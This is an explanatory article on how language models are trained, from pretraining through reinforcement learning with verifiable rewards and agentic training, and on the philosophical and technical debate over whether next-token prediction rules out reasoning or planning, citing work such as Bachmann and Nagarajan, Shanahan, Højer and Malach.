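# Next-word prediction and reasoning in language models

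## How is a language model trained, and where does next-word prediction come in?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, and it can write the rest by adding one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Each model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A model may have anywhere from millions to over a trillion weights, and training sets their values. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next word in a very large body of text. They then adjust the same weights further using example answers, rewards and practice in using tools.

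Critics and defenders both call the resulting system next-word prediction, but they disagree over whether it can reason. The phrase does not help settle the disagreement, because it describes some stages of training much better than others.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

The "words" a language model predicts are tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to one. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over all the other tokens, including "a", "located" and "Lyon".

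Training compares this distribution with the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If that probability was 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it was 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. An optimisation procedure then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weights slightly that way. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a pretrained model. The data doesn't need human labels, because the text already contains the correct next tokens. The loss depends only on the probability given to the true token, however the network computed it.

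The usual measure during pretraining is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains. For the two tokens above, the average loss is 1.61 and the perplexity is 5, which is what a model would get by choosing evenly among five tokens each time. Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so comparisons between models often use bits per byte instead, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes.

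Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace next-word prediction back to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined the entropy of a language as the average information in bits that each letter carries. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes how Shannon estimated it for English by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and giving them the right letter after each wrong guess. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right (69%). In a second version, the guesser kept trying until they found the right letter, and got 79 of 102 on the first try. Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter, based on tests in which the guesser knew up to 100 preceding letters. No predictor, human or machine, can have an average loss below the entropy of the text.

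### The chain rule and the two modes of prediction

One next-token probability covers one token. The probability of a whole response $r_1, r_2, \dots$ to a prompt $p$ comes from multiplying such probabilities together:

$$P(r_1, r_2, \dots \mid p) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid p, r_1 \dots r_{i-1})$$

The probability of a whole response is the probability of its first token given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability. Defenders of next-token prediction like to appeal to it because it holds for any distribution over sequences. It also means that lowering the summed loss on a text is the same as raising the probability of the complete text. For example, if the two tokens of a response have probabilities 0.8 and 0.05, the response has a probability of 0.04. The negative natural logarithm of 0.04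 is about 3.2, which is the sum of the two tokens' losses.

There are two quite different situations in which a model predicts a next token, and a good deal turns on the difference.

The first is training. The network receives the true text up to each position, whatever it would have produced there itself, and its target is the true next token. This is teacher forcing. In the notation of Bachmann and Nagarajan, it searches for weights $\theta$ that maximise

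$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \mathrm{LM}_\theta(r_i; p, r_1 \dots r_{i-1})\right]$$

where LM stands for the model's probability and the average runs over the prompts and responses in the data. Shannon's guesser worked under the same arrangement, since the correct letter always went down on the page before the next guess.

The second situation is use, when no true text exists yet. Software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the response ends. This is called autoregressive generation, and the model's own earlier tokens take the place of the true ones used in training.

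Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. In training, it incurs a loss of 1.2 on "Canberra", and the text it receives for the next position contains "Canberra" whatever it predicted, which is called teacher forcing. In use, the software picks "Sydney" six times out of ten, and the rest of the text has to continue from there. Bachmann and Nagarajan criticize debates about next-token prediction for conflating these two processes. The familiar worry that small errors compound over a long answer is about generation, while the worry that a model in training can rely on the part of the answer it has already received is about teacher forcing.

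### Pretraining and imitation

Whatever further training a model receives, it still produces text one token at a time from a probability distribution. The stages of training differ in the quantity that developers try to raise or lower.

Commercial developers seldom publish their whole training procedure, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, releasing the data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining models of 7 and 32 billion weights on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources and academic PDFs. Two shorter stages followed. The first used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general question answering, and the second used 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the models can handle. A model that has completed pretraining but no further training is called a base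 model. The 100-billion-token mix deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", which are written-out reasoning of the kind rewarded in later training. A recent base model may therefore have already trained on worked reasoning, as one more kind of text to predict.

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, usually starts by correcting this through imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with responses worth copying and train the model to predict those responses. This stage uses the same loss and teacher forcing as pretraining, but different data.

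For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.27 million such examples, in which the response opens with a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They reused existing responses and generated more with two earlier models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, rather than asking people to write them. For one large set of programming problems, they kept the solutions that passed automatically generated test cases. Imitation is therefore still prediction of existing text in the strict sense, although another model may have written the text and a filter may have selected it.

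*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) notes that imitation raises the likelihood of the expert's action without giving the model any signal about how that action compares with the alternatives. More imitation can also stop helping. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their imitation-trained model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open reasoning model, its performance got worse.

### Training on preferences and on checked answers

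In the original form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to approximate those judgements. The language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the expected score. The language model is no longer being trained to predict existing text at this stage, because it has no reference response to match and receives only a score for what it wrote.

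Direct preference optimization, a later and simpler method, doesn't use a reward model. It takes pairs of existing responses, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. As in pretraining, the texts exist beforehand, but half of them are texts the model should become relatively less likely to produce. The preferences don't have to come from people. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion weights, assuming that the larger model usually reasons better. Training on the same Qwen3 32B traces by imitation had done harm, but the traces proved useful when each was paired with a worse response.

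Where a program can check an answer, developers can drop the question of preference altogether. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it through a verifier that returns a reward $r$ of 1 if the model's final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. The training maximises the expected reward,

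$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y$ is a response that the model itself generated. For mathematics the check is a comparison with the known result, for code a set of tests.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several attempts at each problem and scores each against the others. If two of eight attempts are correct, and correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts then score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

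Reinforcement learning still adjusts the log-probabilities of tokens, as pretraining does. But the model generates these tokens itself, and their probability goes up or down depending on the outcome of the check. In the basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the chain of thought can take any course that tends to lead to a correct answer. A language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples.

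RLVR also makes autoregressive generation part of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy that went into Olmo 3 and describes two workloads: a generator that writes attempts and a trainer that updates the weights on them. The attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the trainer's processors were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the generator. Writing attempts took 87% of the energy that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used after imitation.

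These later stages are small compared with pretraining, at least in this family of models. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days for all its pretraining stages and about 9 for post-training. According to Morrison and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens for that model, roughly one for every 300 tokens of pretraining. Even so, the smaller reasoning model's score on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 57.6% after imitation to 62.7% after preference training and 64.6% after reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether such gains amount to new ability, and they often study the question using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

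### Training with tools

In the training stages described so far, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and stops. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) therefore treats preference training as a degenerate, single-step decision process. It contrasts this with agentic training, in which the model acts in an environment that changes as it acts.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the basic agent loop. The model receives a goal and a first observation, such as an instruction to repair a program and the program's files. It writes a chain of thought and then an action, which is also text, such as a command to run the tests. The environment executes the command and returns a second observation, in this case the error messages. The model keeps reasoning and acting in this way until it submits a final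 answer or runs out of steps. The harness is the software that passes text back and forth, calls the tools and tracks the state. Van Duijn and colleagues define an "agentic" language model as the model and its harness together.

Researchers usually formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state, such as the full contents of a computer's disk, and the model observes only part of it. The objective in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) is the expected success rate over whole trajectories. A trajectory is the complete record of a run from first observation to last action, and it counts as 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), a verifier may check the environment's final state or the entire trajectory against the task's requirements, so it need not look at a written answer.

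This objective does not refer to existing text. The model still generates each action token by token, but it also reads tool results, which come from the environment rather than from the training data or its own earlier output. Each result enters the context and affects the tokens that follow. *EnvACE* (2026) describes the conventional boundary, in which the model produces actions and the environment produces observations, and proposes to cross it. The same model also learns to write the observations that its actions would produce, so that in use it can rehearse several candidate actions in text before carrying out the most promising one in the real environment.

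## What does "just predicting the next word" claim, and what would count as reasoning?

Someone who says a chatbot is just predicting the next word may mean any of three things. The objective claim is that developers trained the model to predict the next token. The output claim is that the model produces text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The process claim is that the computation behind each distribution only matches surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other.

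Only the process claim conflicts with reasoning, but people tend to argue for it by citing the other two. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the core of one famous sceptical argument as the claim that developers train language models solely to predict the next word, and that the models have no true comprehension of the content. The first part is about training and the second is about what happens inside the model, so the second does not follow from the first without further argument.

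The objective claim, that a model is trained to predict the next word, is true of pretraining and imitation but not of preference training or reinforcement learning. The output claim, that a model produces its answer one word at a time, is true at every stage. Yann LeCun's objection that small errors compound over a long answer is based on the output claim.

### From the objective to the process

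A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, could print a proof one symbol at a time, giving a probability of 1 to the next symbol of the proof at each step. The output claim is true of this machine, yet it works by logic. The claim could also be true of "Blockhead", a machine in a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981 and that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, bring into this debate. Blockhead could print its replies one token at a time too, but it does no reasoning, because it looks up each reply in a giant database of all possible conversations.

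Both machines would have a training loss of zero on a text consisting of the prover's own proofs, so the loss doesn't distinguish them either. If training had produced either machine, the objective claim would be true as well.

"Redescription fallacy" is Millière and Buckner's name for inferring "all it does is predict tokens" from "developers pretrained it to predict tokens". They object that this inference ignores the later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They add that real language models aren't literally Blockheads, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that isn't in their training data.

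In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) say that a sceptic who argues from a model's training that it lacks a mental capacity must show two things. Explaining an output by training must rule out explaining it by reasoning, and the explanation from training must be the better one. They doubt that it rules out reasoning, because "next-token prediction on broad data" covers many different tasks, including completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but nothing in the objective prevents it from learning. They also doubt that the explanation from training is better, since it fits any output after the fact and predicts none in advance.

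They accept the sceptic's argument in one case. If a model reports conscious experiences, the many such reports in its training text plausibly explain the output completely. A copied report of pain uses the same words as a sincere one, but reasoning can be tested with new problems, which copying will not usually solve.

### Arguments against the word "just"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) fully accepts the output claim and still finds the results remarkable. He writes that when a user types the premises about Socrates, the user is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He calls it an engineering fact that language models work this way. He also holds that predicting likely words is enough to solve some reasoning problems that are not in the training text, though unreliably.

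His explanation is that the model represents the distribution of text written by an enormous number of people. In that distribution, the most likely continuation of a well-phrased problem is an attempt to solve it. Since people have published many problems with correct answers, the most likely attempt is sometimes correct. Patterns can also carry over to new material. After "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the most likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck".

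Shanahan denies that a plain language model has beliefs, because it has no access to a world to check its words against. He does not extend that argument to reasoning, because the validity of an inference does not depend on its content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. A theorem prover is "faithful" to logic in the sense that the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the inference. Shanahan says that to trust a plain language model's arguments fully, someone would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism of that kind. Finding one would count against the process claim, which he leaves open.

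Shanahan, writing before the first reasoning models, held that a model fine-tuned on human preferences is still a model of human text, though slightly skewed. That view is harder to defend for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because their chains of thought need not resemble anything a person wrote.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why we should call a language model just a token predictor rather than just a number cruncher, since it works by multiplying arrays of numbers. They answer that it is a token predictor because developers adjusted those numbers to make it predict tokens. But a thing can be reworked for a new purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer reworked it for play with colours and moulds. They still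 class WD-40 as a water displacer, because its makers designed it to displace water and, although many people use it as a lubricant, there is little evidence that the company ever reworked the basic product for lubrication. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, because after pretraining developers optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

This is a good reply to the objective claim about a finished chatbot. It is much weaker for a base model, which, like WD-40, was made for one purpose and is used for others. It also doesn't address the process claim, because a machine's function doesn't determine how it works. A machine optimised for answering questions could do so by looking the answers up.

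Their other argument is about explanation. A model that answers questions about baseball and a model that gives baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at describing how to whisk an egg. They compare the "just" view with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Biologists found that they also had to study how genes work together in a genome and how organisms develop. Similarly, token prediction describes how a model assembles a paragraph but leaves out the structure it has learned. A defender of "just" could reply that the two models had different training texts. That is true and explains the baseball case quite well, but it explains less about why a model solves one new problem and fails on another. If simple word statistics predicted those successes and failures as well as any higher-level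 account did, the argument from explanation would fail.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that people who say "just" often fail to name what capacity is supposedly missing. They call this habit "Justaism", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By the same logic, they suggest, humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproduction. The comparison challenges the assumption that a simple objective can produce only a simple system. They acknowledge that evolution may have worked in a richer environment than text and with stronger pressure towards thought. They also exempt critics who give a substantive theory of what is missing, so their objection shifts the burden of proof but does not answer those critics. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also describe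 a "Just an X" fallacy, but they defend the much stronger thesis that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs and intentions.

Scott Alexander argues that prediction shapes human minds too, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He describes nested levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the genome, and the genome gave humans algorithms for learning from experience. In the most powerful of these, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum isn't thinking about the teacher's next word.

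Alexander's example from a language model is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a clear case of next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model tracks its position in the line using helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those structures, a mechanism unlike a table of which token tends to follow which.

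The analogy depends on predictive coding being roughly right about the brain, and Alexander calls the likeness close but not exact. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns against inferring from similar language that people think like language models, since similar output does not imply similar cognitive architecture. This warning only partly applies to Alexander's argument, which is based on similar training rather than similar output. But brains predict what happens to a body in a world, while pretraining teaches models to predict text. The analogy makes it plausible that learning to predict can produce a system that reasons, but whether predicting text has done so is a question about particular models.

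### Parrots, kernels and retrieval

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever larger language models. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how those forms combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that human conversation works because each party models what the other knows and intends. A language model never shared thoughts with a listener during training, so in their view it produces text without communicative intent or a model of the world or the reader. Readers find the text coherent because they supply the meaning themselves, as they habitually do with language.

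This argument names the missing capacity, so the complaint about "Justaism" doesn't apply. But it is mainly an argument about understanding. It applies to reasoning only if nobody can reason without grasping what the premises are about, and Shanahan's squirgles example is a reason to doubt that.

It is also hard to say what observation could count against the argument, because if understanding requires a certain kind of history, no performance can supply that history. Researchers can test a stronger claim that others have built on the phrase, that surface statistics are enough to explain whatever a model does. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks where surface statistics would favor one answer and the instructions another. They described fictional languages with rare or unattested features in ordinary English, then asked models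 to write in them without showing any sample output. A correct answer would therefore be improbable as ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without a chain of thought, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule.

For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and for most rules most models did. Some outputs matched complicated translation keys exactly. The base model, the cleanest test of next-token prediction on its own, shifted less in the expected direction. These are initial results on a subset of the planned rules. Zimmerman and colleagues present them as proof that some abstraction mediated by meaning exists, but explicitly not as proof of reasoning. The results count against the claim that surface statistics explain everything, but they don't affect the argument from history.

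Højer (2025) makes a more formal case in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. A model has a finite vocabulary $V$ and takes in at most $L$ tokens of context, so mathematically it is a function $\kappa_\theta$ that maps each context to a probability distribution over the next token. Such a function is a Markov kernel, and the text it generates is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one (here, the last $L$ tokens). Højer calls the kernel implicit because the weights determine it and nobody writes it out as a table.

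He then compares this with common definitions of reasoning, such as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. Nothing in the training objective enforces logic. If a model behaves consistently, it does so because it learned to reproduce regularities in its training data, and it may break the pattern at any time. Højer concludes that the definitions do not fit and that researchers should speak of "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction from data.

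His paper offers two ways to measure how logical the kernel is. Let $t$ be a change to a prompt $x$ that preserves its logic, such as a new name for a character. The model is approximately invariant if

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model gives the answer "12" a probability of 0.9 and "10" a probability of 0.1 in a problem about Sophie's apples, and 0.7 and 0.3 when the apples are Omar's. The distance is 0.2, where a perfectly stable model would have zero. The other measure takes a rule of logic $r$ that leads from $x$ to a conclusion $y$, and requires that $\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$. A small $\delta_r$ means that the model nearly always draws the conclusion. The prompt has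 to ask for it, though, since even a perfect logician might follow two premises with some other sentence.

Both measures are useful, but the Markov description itself proves little about reasoning. Any program with bounded input that outputs probabilities for the next symbol is a Markov kernel, including the theorem prover with its proof. The description restates the output claim in mathematical terms and leaves open how the probabilities are computed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, a table with one row for each possible context would need $10^{5000}$ rows, while the largest models have around $10^{12}$ weights. A network must therefore compute the probabilities by a far more compact procedure, and the argument is about what that procedure is.

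Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee consistency, but people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either. Humans judge an invalid argument more favourably when they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner cite work by Lampinen and colleagues that found similar effects in language models. Good scores wouldn't persuade Højer to call the models reasoners, since he writes that they would only illustrate the stability of the kernel. His objection is therefore partly about terminology, and experiments can't settle that part.

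Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has proposed that language models perform approximate retrieval. On his account, a model reconstructs something close to training text that fits the prompt, rather than returning stored text exactly as a database would, and the result can easily pass for reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a closely related position, that models succeed by interpolating on problems similar enough to their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them.

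This hypothesis has the advantage of being testable. It predicts that accuracy should fall as problems get further from the training text, and that familiar wording should mislead models. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then declares that the boy is "my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report in *Deflating Deflationism* that models still gave this answer when the riddle was altered so that the mother had died in the crash. They also point out that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark will often answer "two", forgetting that it was Noah. An error of this kind shows that the reasoner took a shortcut on that question, but it doesn't show that the reasoner can only take shortcuts.

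Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that models aren't just regurgitating text, because there isn't enough training data in the world for them to answer by copying. He adds that even if a model did reproduce an existing text, choosing the right one would be a hard inference problem. The first point is a strong argument against literal copying. The second would also imply that search engines reason, since they choose among existing texts too, and few people would accept that.

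Accuracy that holds up as problems get further from anything in the training text would count against approximate retrieval. Researchers have to fix the measure of distance before the test. Otherwise, a defender of the retrieval account can explain any success as the retrieval of a more abstract template. Zimmerman and colleagues observe that almost everything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be arbitrarily abstract.

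### Definitions of reasoning

Several of these disagreements come from different definitions of reasoning, and Millière and Buckner survey the main definitions. On the most demanding ones, reasoning is something a whole person does. The philosopher Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", for example, requires the reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion. If a model has no beliefs or other attitudes, it cannot do this, so it cannot reason in this sense.

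Others find this too intellectual because it would rule out unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation. In content-specific computation, the step depends on the particular content, as when a system has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". In non-content-specific computation, the same procedure applies whatever the content is, as with modus ponens, which infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a stricter standard, requiring inputs with a language-like structure and a logical rule that preserves truth. Buckner's own minimum standard is looser and allows inference by flexible comparison of map-like or image-like representations, without any formal logic.

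Rothschild's standard is based on performance: a system reasons in a domain-general way if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, and does so by more than memorisation or its near equivalent. He thinks language models meet this standard, though he acknowledges that they are weak at long and exact arguments. A theorem prover meets Shea's standard in its own domain but fails Rothschild's because it lacks breadth.

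### Four working criteria

Evidence about language models bears on reasoning to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The model answers correctly on problems that are not in its training text.
2. Its answers remain stable when only irrelevant features of a problem change.
3. The answers depend causally on intermediate steps.
4. The model succeeds without a person supplying the key idea.

Novel problems are meant to rule out copying, but novelty comes in degrees. Changing the names in a published problem produces new text but perhaps not a new problem. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that how much novelty is needed is an unresolved theoretical question, and that sceptics who cite models' failures ought to answer it.

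The stability requirement is meant to rule out answers that depend on surface cues, but it is hard to decide which changes are irrelevant and what a failure means. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but a tokenizer may split the word into three pieces, so the network has no direct access to its letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception. Such a failure is weak evidence of faulty logic. An arithmetic answer that changes with the name of the person holding the apples is stronger evidence.

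Blockhead fails the causal dependence condition, however good its conversation is. When a person works through a proof on paper, each line depends on earlier ones, and a mistake in one tends to spoil what follows. A model's intermediate steps may be in its chain of thought or in the network's internal activity. Text that looks like a derivation does not establish causal dependence, because a model could write it and reach the answer in another way. Experiments on written traces have given sceptics some support on this point.

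A model meets the last condition, independence, if nobody gives it the decisive insight. A person may still choose the problem, provide a calculator or check the result. In Zimmerman and colleagues' experiments, the prompt stated each language's rules, so success showed that the models could apply a rule but did not show that they could find one. A prompt with worked examples of the required method reveals even more.

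A model can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and can meet one but fail another. The conditions are functional, meaning they concern what a system does and how it reaches its answers, and some philosophers would reject them for that reason. Anyone who holds the Taking Condition could accept every positive result and still deny that the model reasons, because the conditions don't require it to regard its premises as reasons. Those who follow Bender and colleagues could say that the model lacks the history that gives words their meaning. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, object to starting from low-level computational details, and would probably see no need to inspect intermediate steps before crediting a system with thought.

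## Does the prediction objective rule out reasoning or planning?

People often plan before they act, and go back when a plan fails. A language model commits to one token after another, so it can seem to improvise well without ever working anything out. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe this view of next-token predictors as a small but growing belief. If it were correct, we would not need to test particular models to know whether they can reason. Whether it is correct depends on what a next-token predictor can represent, what it can carry out one token at a time, and what next-token training can teach it.

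### What a next-token predictor can represent

People who argue that the prediction objective allows for planning usually start from the chain rule of probability. If a predictor gives each next token exactly the probability it has in a careful planner's writing, given the text so far, then drawing tokens from the predictor one at a time produces the same distribution of texts as the planner does. The same is true for any other source of text.

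Suppose a writer picks an animal, choosing "cat" 50% of the time, "dog" 30% and "owl" 20%, and then puts the right article in front of it. The predictor has to start with the article, and it gives "a" a probability of 80% and "an" 20%. After "a", it gives "cat" 62.5% and "dog" 37.5%. After "an", it gives "owl" 100%. Multiplying the article and noun probabilities gives 50% for "a cat", 30% for "a dog" and 20% for "an owl", the same as the writer's choices. Nobody could therefore tell the two apart from their output, even though the writer chooses the noun first and the predictor produces it last.

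The 0.8 for "a" is the total probability of all the animals that take "a", so this prediction depends on which words could come later. Similarly, the right probability for the first line of a proof may depend on which first lines lead to a complete proof, so predicting only the next token can still involve considering later ones.

The chain rule shows only that such a predictor exists. By the same argument, there is a next-token predictor that writes out the prime factors of any thousand-digit number, though nobody knows a practical way to compute them on an ordinary computer. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, the argument requires enough context, memory and computation, and does not show whether training would find the predictor.

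Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves a stronger result that also covers training, using a very simple kind of model called a linear predictor. It scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of the tokens before it and picks the highest-scoring one. In a single step, it cannot even compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, because no weighted sum of two bits is above a threshold for 01 and 10 but below it for 00 and 11.

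It can do so if it writes an intermediate token first. Let the bits be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the predictor write a token $z$ that is 1 if $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 \ge 0$, which is true only when both bits are 1. It then writes a second token that is 1 if

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2z - 0.5 \ge 0$$

This computes exclusive or. For the input 11, $z$ is 1 and the sum is −0.5, so the answer is 0. Each step is linear, but between steps the predictor must output a definite token, which turns a sum into a 0 or 1.

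Malach extends this to every function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute efficiently. Each such function has an equivalent circuit of threshold gates like the two above, whose size grows only polynomially with the machine's running time. A linear predictor can write the output of one gate per token until it reaches the answer. If the training data contain all these outputs, teacher forcing splits the task into separate linear problems, one per token, that simple algorithms can solve. So for any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it.

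This result depends on a dataset that includes the gate outputs, so whoever supplies them must already have a procedure for computing the function. Malach acknowledges that the difficulty of learning remains in other forms, and he introduces "length complexity" to measure some of it. Length complexity is the smallest number of tokens that a given kind of predictor must write to compute every function in a given class.

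Malach's main example is parity, where the task is to tell whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of $n$ bits is odd or even. Variants of the usual training method need a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$ to learn this from inputs and answers alone. With only about $\log n$ intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently. Malach also considers predictors that can compute the parity of up to $k$ bits in one step, for which the number of tokens is proportional to $n/k$. Combining 64 bits two at a time takes 63 tokens, while combining them eight at a time takes nine. But for the same family of training methods, the computation needed to learn each intermediate step grows exponentially with $k$.

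Malach also trained a simple network of 775 million weights to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples with the long multiplication written out. The network had no attention, the mechanism today's language models use to relate the tokens of a text to each other. It got 96.9% of unseen products exactly right, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5 on the same problems and 5.3% for GPT-4 in another group's test. The comparison isn't fair to the GPT models, which were general systems, while Malach's network was trained on a single task with a vocabulary he designed for it. But the experiment shows how far written-out steps can make up for a weak architecture.

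Most current language models are Transformers, which can do much more in a single step than linear predictors but still have a limit. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. This limits how many operations the model can do in sequence to produce one token, however long the problem is. Suppose a puzzle lists who handed a parcel to whom and asks who has it after 1,000 handovers. If each layer follows one handover, a network with 60 layers can follow only 60. This puzzle has a shortcut, because the layers could instead combine handovers into pairs, then fours, then eights, so that ten layers would cover 1,024. If a problem has no such shortcut, a long enough version of it will require more sequential operations than the network can do in one step.

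Intermediate tokens relax this limit because each new token starts another pass through all the layers, with the earlier results as input. A model that writes down who has the parcel after each handover needs to follow only one handover per pass. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) and by Feng and colleagues (2023) showing that Transformers can compute more if they generate a chain of thought. Fixed depth is therefore an obstacle to answering immediately, and models get around it through autoregressive generation, which critics often blame for the models' weaknesses.

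### What it can carry out

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called autoregressive language models "doomed". One of his reasons, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, is that any token may take the model outside the set of correct answers. If each token does this with probability $e$, the first token is safe with probability $1-e$ and the first two with probability $(1-e)^2$. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

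$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 0.13 of being fully correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of a fully correct answer falls to one half at about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and about 700 tokens for 0.1%. Better training lowers the error rate, but that probability still approaches zero as answers get longer.

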